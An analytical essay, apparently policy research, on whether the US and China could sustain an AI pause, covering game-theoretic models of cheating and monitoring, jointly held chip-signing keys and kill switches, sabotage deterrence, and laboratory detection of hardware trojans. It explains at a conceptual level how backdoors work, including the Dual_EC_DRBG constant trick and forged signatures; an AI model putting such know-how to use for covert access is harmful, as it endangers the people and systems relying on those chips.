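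Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up faster the later it started. Catching up would take 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. Monitoring has to become more intensive to keep the same 32% chance of detection in this shorter period, which raises its cost to each country from 0.86 to 1.80. The agreement is worth only 1.5 more than an open race, so by then neither country would accept the monitoring. In the example, the agreement can last until month 18.9.

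A delay in responding moves the last workable date earlier by more than the length of the delay. If the leader needed one month to restart its programme after catching the follower cheating, the last workable date would fall to month 14.8, and with a two-month delay it would fall to month 10.9. This supports Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification, because a government whose chips were still locked into an old ruleset would face this kind of delay.

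Agreement is also harder when the two sides are nearly equal. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement could start at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, though one could at half that cost. Committing both countries to the same verified safety research would also help, extending the agreement to month 25.5 in the main example.

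Gan's model differs most from Aarne and Petrie's in its treatment of fear. In theirs, a greater risk of catastrophe always makes cheating less attractive. In Gan's, it can also make retaliation less attractive. When Gan used the risks from the scenario behind the example, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart was therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Safety research during the pause eventually made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement was workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Aarne and Petrie's model cannot show fear discouraging retaliation, because it gives losing the same value as catastrophe, so a betrayed state has nothing to lose by racing.

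### When fear of catastrophe leads to restraint

Other recent models disagree about whether shared danger is enough to stop a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

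*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning safely. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough and race if they fear it too little, with a race most likely when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, the outcome may depend on trust, or a cautious leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. A stable pause is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium looks limited now but is growing.

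The more pessimistic models start from the danger that the other side will go first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first state to deploy human-level AI receives, on average,

πV − (1 − π)D − I

when the winner takes everything. Here π is the chance that the system is safe, V is the value of winning, D is the cost of a global catastrophe and I is the investment. Suppose a state expects its rival to deploy an equally risky system tomorrow. It will face the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, whether it deploys first or waits. That loss cancels out of the comparison, and going first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D may be.

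Fear of catastrophe therefore encourages a state to hold back only if it believes that doing so will prevent the catastrophe. An agreement could create that belief, but only if each side could see that the other had stopped.

### Promises that a stronger state could later ignore

Two governments might be unable to make a deal even if they understood each other perfectly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because a cheater loses the benefits of future cooperation, but they do not help here because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

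Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, whichever attacks first wins 70% of the time, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 to either state, so each needs at least 0.6 from a peaceful settlement. Together they need 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide. If each lost 0.25 by fighting, each would need only 0.45 and a settlement could hold. In general, no peaceful settlement can hold without outside enforcement when the advantage of attacking first over being attacked (here 0.7 minus 0.3, or 0.4) is greater than the two states' combined losses from fighting.

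Fearon doubted that this alone explains many wars, and thought shifts in power mattered more. A rising state can promise restraint, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is stronger, so a declining state may prefer to fight early. Powell (2006) later showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind both problems. Advanced AI could cause such a shift. If Washington expected its lead to widen, it could promise Beijing never to use that lead against China, but Beijing would have little means of enforcing the promise later.

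The best theoretical argument for jointly held keys that can enforce restrictions is that they would make Washington's promise more believable, by giving Beijing a veto that Washington could not easily take back. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain from limiting its own strength in this way, because it may avoid an attack. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that a mutual veto would give the weaker side leverage to slow the leader down or obtain a share of its technology. A country able to make its own chips could still leave the agreement by building new ones without the device, but that would take time, and its rival could react.

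Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment can change the incentives of states that believe their survival is at stake. Their objection is strongest if a state can secretly bypass the device. A shared enforcement key would then be a poor commitment and would also slow the victim's response, so the feature that makes the promise believable would make a betrayal more harmful to the victim.

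Fearon's argument also challenges the view that the AI race is a trust dilemma. Fearon thought that two states should be able to solve the problem by talking if coordination were the only obstacle. If the race continued after serious talks, that would suggest that at least one side preferred to cheat, or that neither could check what the other was doing.

### How much monitoring a rival can tolerate

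*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) is about checking compliance. In its main model, one state can build weapons and another can monitor it. In each period, the first state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to arm in secret. The second decides whether to offer a peaceful settlement or take costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own.

A deal is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter secret arming, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal. The first condition sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum, so there can be no deal if the minimum is above the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

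In this model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that began to arm would gain no more than it would have without a deal, because its rival would know immediately and respond just as it would have anyway. The temptation to cheat therefore rules out an agreement only when the monitoring needed to control it is too dangerous.

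The historical cases fit this reasonably well. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while limits on large warships succeeded because spies could count the ships. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could observe from outside. Coe and Vaynman selected these cases partly for their variety, so the cases show that the problem is common but do not measure how often it prevents a deal.

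AI data centres are large and use a great deal of power, which eases the trade-off because outsiders have some chance of finding them. But Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster of chips may handle commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work. This overlap makes the trade-off worse, since Coe and Vaynman's model implies that monitoring is most dangerous when secrets the agreement permits are kept alongside the activity it restricts. Even a series of summary reports from chips might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is.

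Better technology might not solve this. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying provides less data, and its rival, now less certain, demands more access. AI that improves the detection of forbidden training can also extract more secrets from the same reports and from those the rival stored years earlier. Daley also notes that a leader expecting a lasting advantage would have no reason to accept monitoring that warned the other side.

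Gan's model includes only the cost of monitoring resources such as staff and equipment. Adding the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe would make its agreements end sooner or prevent them from starting. A key that could also stop chips would be even harder to accept, because the monitoring side would learn where the other side is most vulnerable and gain a way to harm it.

### Values and beliefs that nobody has measured

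None of these models uses a measured value for what Washington or Beijing would gain by winning. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The results are very sensitive to such inputs. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe in full-speed development from 75% to 25%, the agreement at baseline monitoring cost lasted only until month 0.1, because there was less danger for it to prevent.

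The risk estimates also don't come from the officials who would decide whether to keep to the agreement. Aarne and Petrie base their 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure because they expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous than the average future. Roussel and colleagues infer growing concern from expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. These are reasonable sources on public and expert opinion, but polls of Americans are weak evidence of what a few senior officials in Beijing believe.

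The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. Vaynman, in a 2026 book on arms control, argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can make agreements possible by leaving rivals less sure what to expect from each other. An agreement that looked impossible under one pair of leaders might be possible under another, but a later change of leadership could also cause it to fail.

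The leaders' own assurances would not show whether they would comply, because each has reasons to mislead the other. With a prize of 1.5 and a 75% chance of winning, a government that privately put the risk of catastrophe at 5% would do better by cheating, while one that put it at 30% would do better by complying. The first government would therefore have good reason to claim that it also put the risk at 30%.

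## The power to switch off a rival's chips: deterrent or reason to strike first

If American and Chinese chips needed both governments' signatures to keep running, either government could stop much of the other's AI work by withholding its signature. That might make both governments careful, but it might also make a crisis more dangerous if the one that acted first gained an advantage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four.

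### The case for a mutual veto

Aarne and Petrie include a mutual veto among several ways to stop AI from upsetting the balance of power. In the simplest version, each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing through an operating licence. In a narrower version, a bloc could block only training runs that advance the frontier in some new way, or much larger deployments of existing models. This would put less of the economy at risk but be harder to build.

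They don't expect governments to use the veto regularly. Its value is the leverage it gives the weaker side, which might otherwise be tempted to use military force before falling further behind.

The leader would give up more than the follower. Aarne and Petrie think the leader would much rather promise not to develop anything that threatens its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and keep the rest of its lead. But nobody can list every threatening technology in advance. By the time an unforeseen threat appeared, the follower would be far behind economically and have less to bargain with, so it has good reason to want a veto early.

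The veto works as a deterrent only if a chip needs the rival's signature. If either government could license chips alone, the veto would no longer be a deterrent or a danger.

### Deterrence by sabotage and its critics

Aarne and Petrie call the mutual veto a less explosive variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. MAIM starts from the claim that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. To prevent this, those rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by covertly spoiling its training runs and, if that failed, by physically damaging its data centres. Each government would know that its own project was vulnerable in the same way, so none would dare to try to gain dominance.

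The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and critics have mostly attacked that comparison. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and that retaliation is very likely to succeed. AI, by contrast, advances in small steps, so it is not obvious when to attack, and a country can rebuild a wrecked data centre. Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. In 2018, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Beijing might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

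Governments would also need to see what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Even good intelligence would not be enough because, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, the threat slows a project only if the people running it believe that sabotage or military escalation is a serious risk.

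Mazarr makes a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Nuclear deterrence made striking first pointless because each side could retaliate after being hit, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government studying the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, in which case no single moment would justify an attack.

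Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are judging a preemptive scheme by the standards of retaliation. They argue that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They name fully automated AI research, in which AI systems engineer their successors, as a red line. They cite projections that this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that threats can work without a precise line, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

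Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on attribution is convincing, but their answer on instability is weaker. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whatever doctrine governments adopted. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a standing threat of preemption makes the race safer. They rely on additions to the basic threat to do that, such as agreed steps of escalation, continuing talks and verification. The RAND critics also argued that a government threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project, because halting it would mean losing the same thing sabotage would have taken. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still slow a determined government by forcing it to spend heavily on defences.

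### What a signing key would change

A signing key would avoid some of these problems. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But refusing to license the chips could stop them at every site, including hidden ones, as long as the licensing system covered those chips. It would also be fairly clear who had refused, because only two governments could sign.

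A country whose AI chips were switched off would still have its signing key, so it could refuse to license its rival's chips in return. Cold War strategists thought deterrence depended on this ability to retaliate after an attack. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter questioned the common belief that deterrence followed automatically once both sides could deliver nuclear weapons. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling argued that concern about surprise attack could reverse the usual advice on disarmament, because a country needs enough missiles left after the first blow to retaliate. A key kept offline in a vault should be much more likely to survive an attack than a missile. In this respect, joint custody would be closer to nuclear deterrence than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is.

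The incentive to act first also depends on the licence's design. If both governments must renew one common ruleset, a refusal by either stops covered chips in both countries on the same day, so neither gains by refusing first unless some of its own chips would keep running. If each government separately licenses the other's chips, or can send them an emergency stop command, one country's chips could stop while the other's still worked. Acting first could then bring an advantage, even if only until the other side retaliated.

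A shutdown would also be easy to carry out. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, notes that when an attack demands very little of the attacker, even a tiny chance of success may be enough to tempt someone to try it. A government that would never consider using missiles in a trade dispute might still withhold a signature.

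### How fear alone could lead to a shutdown

Two governments that both want peace could still shut down each other's chips. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational players can reason their way into attacking because each fears that the other will attack out of fear.

Suppose each government can stop the other's chips at once, and Washington is deciding whether to act first. It values the possible outcomes as follows.

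| | Beijing was not going to act | Beijing was about to act |
|---|---|---|
| Washington waits | 0 | −10 |
| Washington shuts down Beijing's chips first | −2 | −6 |

If Washington shuts down Beijing's chips unprovoked, it loses 2 through retaliation and lost trade. If Beijing shuts down Washington's chips first, Washington loses 10. If Beijing was about to act anyway, Washington reduces its loss to 6 by moving first, perhaps because it can use its own AI for a few days while Beijing's is down.

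Let p be the chance that Beijing is about to act. Waiting is worth −10p on average. Acting first is worth −2(1 − p) − 6p, or −2 − 4p. Acting first is therefore better when 6p > 2, or p > 1/3. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, Washington would shut down Beijing's chips even though it thought Beijing would probably have left Washington's alone.

More generally, the threshold is

c / (c + g),

where c is the cost of an unprovoked shutdown (here 2) and g is what a government saves by moving first against a rival that was about to act (here 10 − 6 = 4).

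Schelling's "multiplier" can raise two governments' fears past this threshold. Suppose each begins with a 20% fear that the other will strike for its own reasons. Each then realises that the other might also strike out of fear, so it adds half of the fear it attributes to the other to its original 20%. Its fear rises to 30%, then 35%, and would eventually settle at 40%. At 35%, both would do better to strike, even though neither has learned anything new about the other's plans.

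The danger is greatest when the initial fear is high. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks leaders are unlikely to calmly plan a disarming nuclear strike, and sees more risk in reciprocal fear during an intense crisis or the opening of a war. A confrontation over Taiwan is the obvious candidate for such a crisis, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in war.

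No government is known to have shut down a rival's AI chips, so there is no real case for testing whether the power to do so would deter a rival or encourage a first strike. The numbers above are invented and are useful only for working out which features of a scheme would make a shutdown more or less tempting.

### Speed, dependence and reversal

Speed is the easiest of these features to control. If a government can act only by letting a licence expire, its rival has weeks to negotiate, move urgent work to other machines or prepare a response. If this delay cuts the loss from being struck first from 10 to 7 and changes nothing else, moving first reduces the loss by only 1, and the threshold for doing so rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Neither government would then act, even though the spiral of fear in the example would still reach 40%.

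The two governments could agree on a minimum notice period before any shutdown and have the chips enforce it. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that enemies could work together against surprise attack without giving up their own military policies. The notice period would also have to apply to firmware updates, since an update could otherwise introduce an immediate shutdown. The delay would make the keys less useful in an emergency, such as a dangerous training run that both governments wanted to halt that day.

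The effect of dependence varies with who depends on the chips. Suppose hospitals and banks in both countries need them, and both sides' chips will end up switched off whoever moves first. If this adds 4 to the loss in every case except peace, an unprovoked shutdown leaves a government 6 worse off than peace, while moving first against a rival that would have struck still saves 4. The threshold for moving first rises to 60%, because each government has more to lose by starting a fight that might never have happened.

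Striking first is more likely to bring an advantage when the dependence is military. If an army needs its AI most in the first hours of a war, a surprise shutdown could do harm that a later one could not. Suppose this raises the loss from being struck first to 14 and the other figures stay the same. Moving first then saves 8, and the threshold falls to 20%.

A military shutdown would also be easy to misread. Fearon notes that disabling a rival's command and communications would work only temporarily, so an attacker trying to remove the rival's nuclear weapons would then have to attack physically or overthrow its government. If those systems relied on covered chips, a government that saw them fail might reasonably conclude that missiles were coming next. Keeping military command systems off covered chips would reduce this risk, but it would also leave some of the most worrying uses of AI outside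 the agreement.

Hospitals and banks could stay within the agreement. Aarne and Petrie propose a permanent baseline under which hospital and bank chips could keep running approved models, while the veto would apply only to chips used for AI research.

A reversible shutdown is better for the country whose chips are switched off, because a chip with a lapsed licence, unlike one with burnt fuses, can restart once somebody signs a new licence. But a government may also be quicker to order a shutdown it can undo. If easy reversal reduced the loss from being struck first to 7, and also reduced the penalty for an unprovoked shutdown from 2 to 0.5, the threshold would be back at 1/3. Reversibility helps most when shutting down a rival without cause still carries a heavy penalty, for example if the treaty automatically suspended some of the offender's own rights.

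RAND researchers have instead sought stability by making AI systems harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr would combine similar protection with formal promises not to attack the other side's AI progress. Resilience reduces the loss from being struck first, so it should calm a crisis. Under a key-based scheme, though, the simplest kind of resilience is a reserve of chips that the keys do not govern, and a large reserve on only one side creates a different problem.

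### When only one side has much to lose

Suppose that a full stoppage of covered chips would do 10 units of harm to Country A and only 3 to Country B, because B does most of its AI work on chips the keys do not govern. B now refuses to sign until A makes some concession. A can also refuse to sign, but B would lose at most 3. A would rather give up anything worth less than 10 than endure the stoppage, and B has reason to hold out for anything worth more than 3. If both countries stood to lose 10, B would be risking as much as A and would have much less reason to try this.

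In this example, both governments have the same legal power, and each holds one of the two required signatures. But only A has reason to fear the other's refusal, so the veto no longer deters both sides and instead gives B leverage over A.

Shutting down B's covered chips first would not help A much, because most of B's computing would continue and B would still have its key. A's remaining choices are to concede, to bypass the device on its own chips, or to respond outside the scheme with cyberattacks, economic sanctions or military threats. Nuclear weapons limit how much B could demand. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can respond to coercion over sufficiently important matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. That should protect A from demands that threaten its survival, but it is a poor response to demands over tariffs or access to technology.

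A country can also be less exposed to a shutdown because its AI is worth less to it. Mueller observes that a country losing the AI race might gladly give up its own AI capability to eliminate its opponent's more valuable one. Even if the keys covered every chip in both countries, the follower could accept a mutual stoppage more easily than the leader. Aarne and Petrie intend the veto to give the follower some such leverage. That leverage is limited when all the follower's chips are covered, because using the veto also halts the follower's own progress. A follower with a large supply of uncovered chips could stop the leader and keep advancing, so the leader would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

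Each government would have to estimate the other's exposure from incomplete information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that between hundreds of thousands and millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner. If A wrongly believed that B had many of them in reserve, A would expect to lose any dispute over renewal and might look for a way to bypass its own devices, even though B was just as exposed.

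## Laboratory tests for hidden switches and backdoors in chips

A chip that needs two governments' signatures protects neither of them if it also responds to a secret command. Beijing would have to rule out such a backdoor in chips designed by an American company, and Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20. Washington would have the same worry about any Chinese-made part. Researchers have tested in the laboratory how well an inspector can find hidden functions. Their numbers are firmer than those from models of states' behaviour, but the chips they tested were much smaller than the AI chips at issue.

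### Where a hidden function could sit

The chipmaker's own engineers could put a hidden function into the design, or unknowingly buy one inside a ready-made circuit from a supplier. A factory could add one to a design that had none. Engineers call a malicious change to the circuit itself a hardware trojan. Someone could also hide the function in firmware, possibly through a signed update years later.

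The cheapest check is electrical testing, in which testers feed the chip inputs and check the outputs. Factories already do this to find manufacturing faults, but a hidden function can stay inactive until the chip receives an input that no tester would happen to try. If the trigger were a single 128-bit number, a machine trying a billion numbers a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding it.

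In side-channel measurement, inspectors look instead for physical traces of a hidden circuit. They record a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions and compare them with those of a chip they know to be clean, because even a dormant circuit can draw a little current. But clean chips from the same factory also differ slightly, and those differences can hide a small added circuit. The method is also little help when a whole product line is under suspicion and nobody has a clean chip.

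In formal checking, engineers state a property of the design mathematically, for example that the processor never starts firmware without two valid signatures, and software tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. A proof would cover the 128-bit trigger that testing would miss, but not a property that nobody thought to state or a change made at the factory.

Reviewers usually check firmware by reading its source code, and AI has made this method much more powerful. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a critical flaw in the start-up firmware of ordinary computers. The flaw, which had been there for 18 years, could let an attacker bypass the signature check at start-up. A government asked to co-sign firmware could now use AI to search it far more thoroughly than its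 engineers could alone. But the search would find honest mistakes as well as planted flaws, and reviewers often couldn't tell from the code which was which.

None of these methods shows directly what the factory built. For that, somebody has to open the chip and look.

### Comparing chips with their design files

The most useful test of this kind is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips, each from a different generation of manufacturing technology. Each generation is named for a size in nanometres, and a smaller number means smaller, denser circuits. Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the group had both the finished chips and the original design files.

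The researchers could not alter a finished chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos changed the design files instead, so that each chip differed from its file in ten places. The rest of the group then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. Each difference represented a change a dishonest factory might make. In some places, the chip had a logic cell, a small standard circuit that carries out one operation, where the file showed only filler. In others, the chip had a different type of cell from the one in the file.

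To see the cells, the group milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together and lined them up with the design file. To find extra cells, it searched the filler areas for vias, the tiny vertical connections that working cells contain. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the file.

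| Generation | Cells | Area examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False reports | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

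The group found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the densest chip. It also reported 517 nonexistent changes among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris affected 161 cells, and at 28 nm a single speck can cover a whole row of cells.

This is a good result for detecting added circuits. It is less clear for replaced cells, because the software missed half of the six on the 28 nm chip. A working trojan would often need several changed cells, and an inspector has to find only one of them. If the software had an independent one-half chance of missing each replacement, a trojan made of five would escape about 3% of the time. But six is a very small sample, and an attacker would choose replacements that look like the original cells under a microscope, so the misses would not be independent.

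Ruhr University Bochum reports that the researchers expected cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and machine learning to improve detection. They published their images and software so that others could try to improve it. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, and a current system could very likely beat the original software, but it could not recover details that the microscope failed to capture.

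Two older experiments show why the imaging method matters. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described a trojan made by changing the electrical properties of existing transistors, without adding or moving any component or wire. In one example, the change made a random-number generator's output far easier to guess, yet the generator still passed its standard tests. Ordinary images of the layout would not show the change, but another group reported in 2014 that a different microscope technique could. In 2016, Yang, Hicks and colleagues had a processor made with a tiny analogue circuit that stayed dormant during ordinary test programs but could later give an attacker control. A careful comparison with the design file should have a better chance of finding this trojan, because it adds a circuit to the chip.

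Designers can also try to leave no room in a chip's layout for an attacker to add a trojan. For *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2024) organised a contest using layouts for a 7 nm process, which is much closer to the process used for current AI chips. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, hardened the layouts, and three attackers tried to insert trojans. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The contest used design files rather than manufactured chips, so its results are better evidence of how hard it is to keep a trojan out than of how hard it would be to find one afterwards.

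For Beijing, the main weakness of comparing a chip with its layout file is that the file itself may contain a backdoor. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors and that the threat comes from manufacturing or transport. If Nvidia had drawn a kill switch into the layout, the finished chip would still match the file. To rule this out, Beijing's engineers would need the confidential design as well as the chip, and they would have to show that the chip's circuit does what the readable version of the design describes and nothing else. Baker and colleagues list this matching step among the problems that still need research.

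### How far the test chips are from an accelerator

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on a surface of about 814 mm², roughly 850 times the area that Puschner and colleagues examined on their 28 nm chip. The H100's features are also much finer. At the speed of that study, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single H100. At the same rate of false reports per square millimetre, the software would wrongly flag about 300,000 places for someone to check. Specialised machines would be faster, but the finer features would need sharper images, which take longer. The H100's successor, Blackwell, is larger still, with 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon.

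Inspectors could concentrate on the much smaller flexHEG guarantee processor, which checks the signatures and does far less than the AI chip beside it. If its makers could fit it into the area of the 90 nm test chip, using the same old technology, one microscope could image it in about a day and a half. Puschner and colleagues found every planted change in the 90 nm chip.

This would be strong evidence that the signature check worked as claimed, but not that the accelerator itself had no hidden functions. A kill switch in the accelerator would operate independently of the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor could reduce the danger by blocking messages that carried a secret command, but a hidden function that ran on a timer or looked for a pattern in ordinary data would be harder to stop.

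### How many chips to test

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can only examine a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000, with the most expensive imaging reserved for some of those. If inspectors choose devices at random at a rate p, and an attacker has altered n of them, the chance that at least one altered device lands in the sample is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

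With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote describes the formula as the chance that none is sampled, but it gives the chance that at least one is.)

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered device. If they recognise one only half the time, p falls in effect to 0.0005.

| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one, if inspection never misses | If inspection misses half |
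|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% |

How worrying these figures are depends on what the attacker wants. Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a forbidden model would take a large number of compromised chips, which sampling should catch. Stealing a powerful model might take only one, and sampling would almost certainly miss it. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered devices, inspectors would have to test about 3% of production. For a batch of 100,000, that means testing 3,000 devices instead of 100.

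A kill switch meant to cripple a whole country would have to be in most of its chips, so almost any sample would include an affected chip. The difficulty would be recognising the switch. The right-hand column of the table assumes that each examination is an independent chance to notice the change. If the microscope cannot detect a certain kind of change, examining more chips won't help. Comparing chips with one another won't help either if all of them carry the same switch.

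Aarne and Petrie propose other safeguards during production. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factories, and chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen testing facilities. Customers would also receive a random mix of devices, so an attacker could not steer altered chips to a particular buyer. No one has tried these safeguards on AI chips, but Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version would probably make production too hard a target to be the weakest point.

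### When the weakness is in the mathematics

A chip can pass all these inspections and still have a hidden switch if the switch is a flaw in the cryptographic method that the chip correctly carries out. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency, NIST, approved in 2006. Computers use such numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can work out the keys.

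The method uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s and releases most of the result as its output. It then computes sP to obtain its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the constants had first picked a number d and set P = dQ. They could take an output, fill in the few missing digits by trial and error, and multiply by d:

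d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives them the generator's next secret number and everything it produces afterwards. Nobody else can feasibly work out d from P and Q.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, identified this possibility in 2007. NIST withdrew the method only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had pointed to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Aarne and Petrie treat the NSA's responsibility as speculation, and the agency has never confirmed it. In 2015, the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced the constant Q with another. If someone did plant the original weakness, they could not stop others from exploiting it with the same technique.

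Weaknesses can also exist without anyone having planted them. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their separate tests of unreleased models had exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the flaws are mathematical, they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

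The public therefore does not know whether the findings affect the signatures on any AI chip. The findings still matter for joint custody because they show that one side's companies and government can learn of such a weakness before the other side does.

### What a secret ability to forge would do to joint custody

A chip with a two-signature rule can check that both signatures are valid, but not who made them. If Washington could compute Beijing's signature from Beijing's public key, it could supply both signatures, and the rule would bind only Beijing. Keeping Beijing's secret key in a vault would not prevent this, because the forger would not need access to it. Splitting a single key between the two governments would also not help, because a forger could imitate the combined signature without either share.

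Forgery would be most useful to a government that wanted to keep its own chips running without the other's consent. In a deadlock over renewal, Washington could forge Beijing's approval and load the new permission only in its own data centres, where Beijing would be unlikely to see the file. Using forgery to stop Beijing's chips would be riskier, because Beijing's engineers would receive an update with a signature their government had never made. Washington could still claim that somebody had stolen the key. A verification-only scheme would prevent forged shutdowns but not forged reports.

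Suspicion alone might prevent an agreement. A working attack on a signature scheme is easy to prove because its discoverers can share the code and let anyone check that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains. But a government has no comparable way to prove that it lacks such an attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the companies reported. Soghoian also thinks that the American process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

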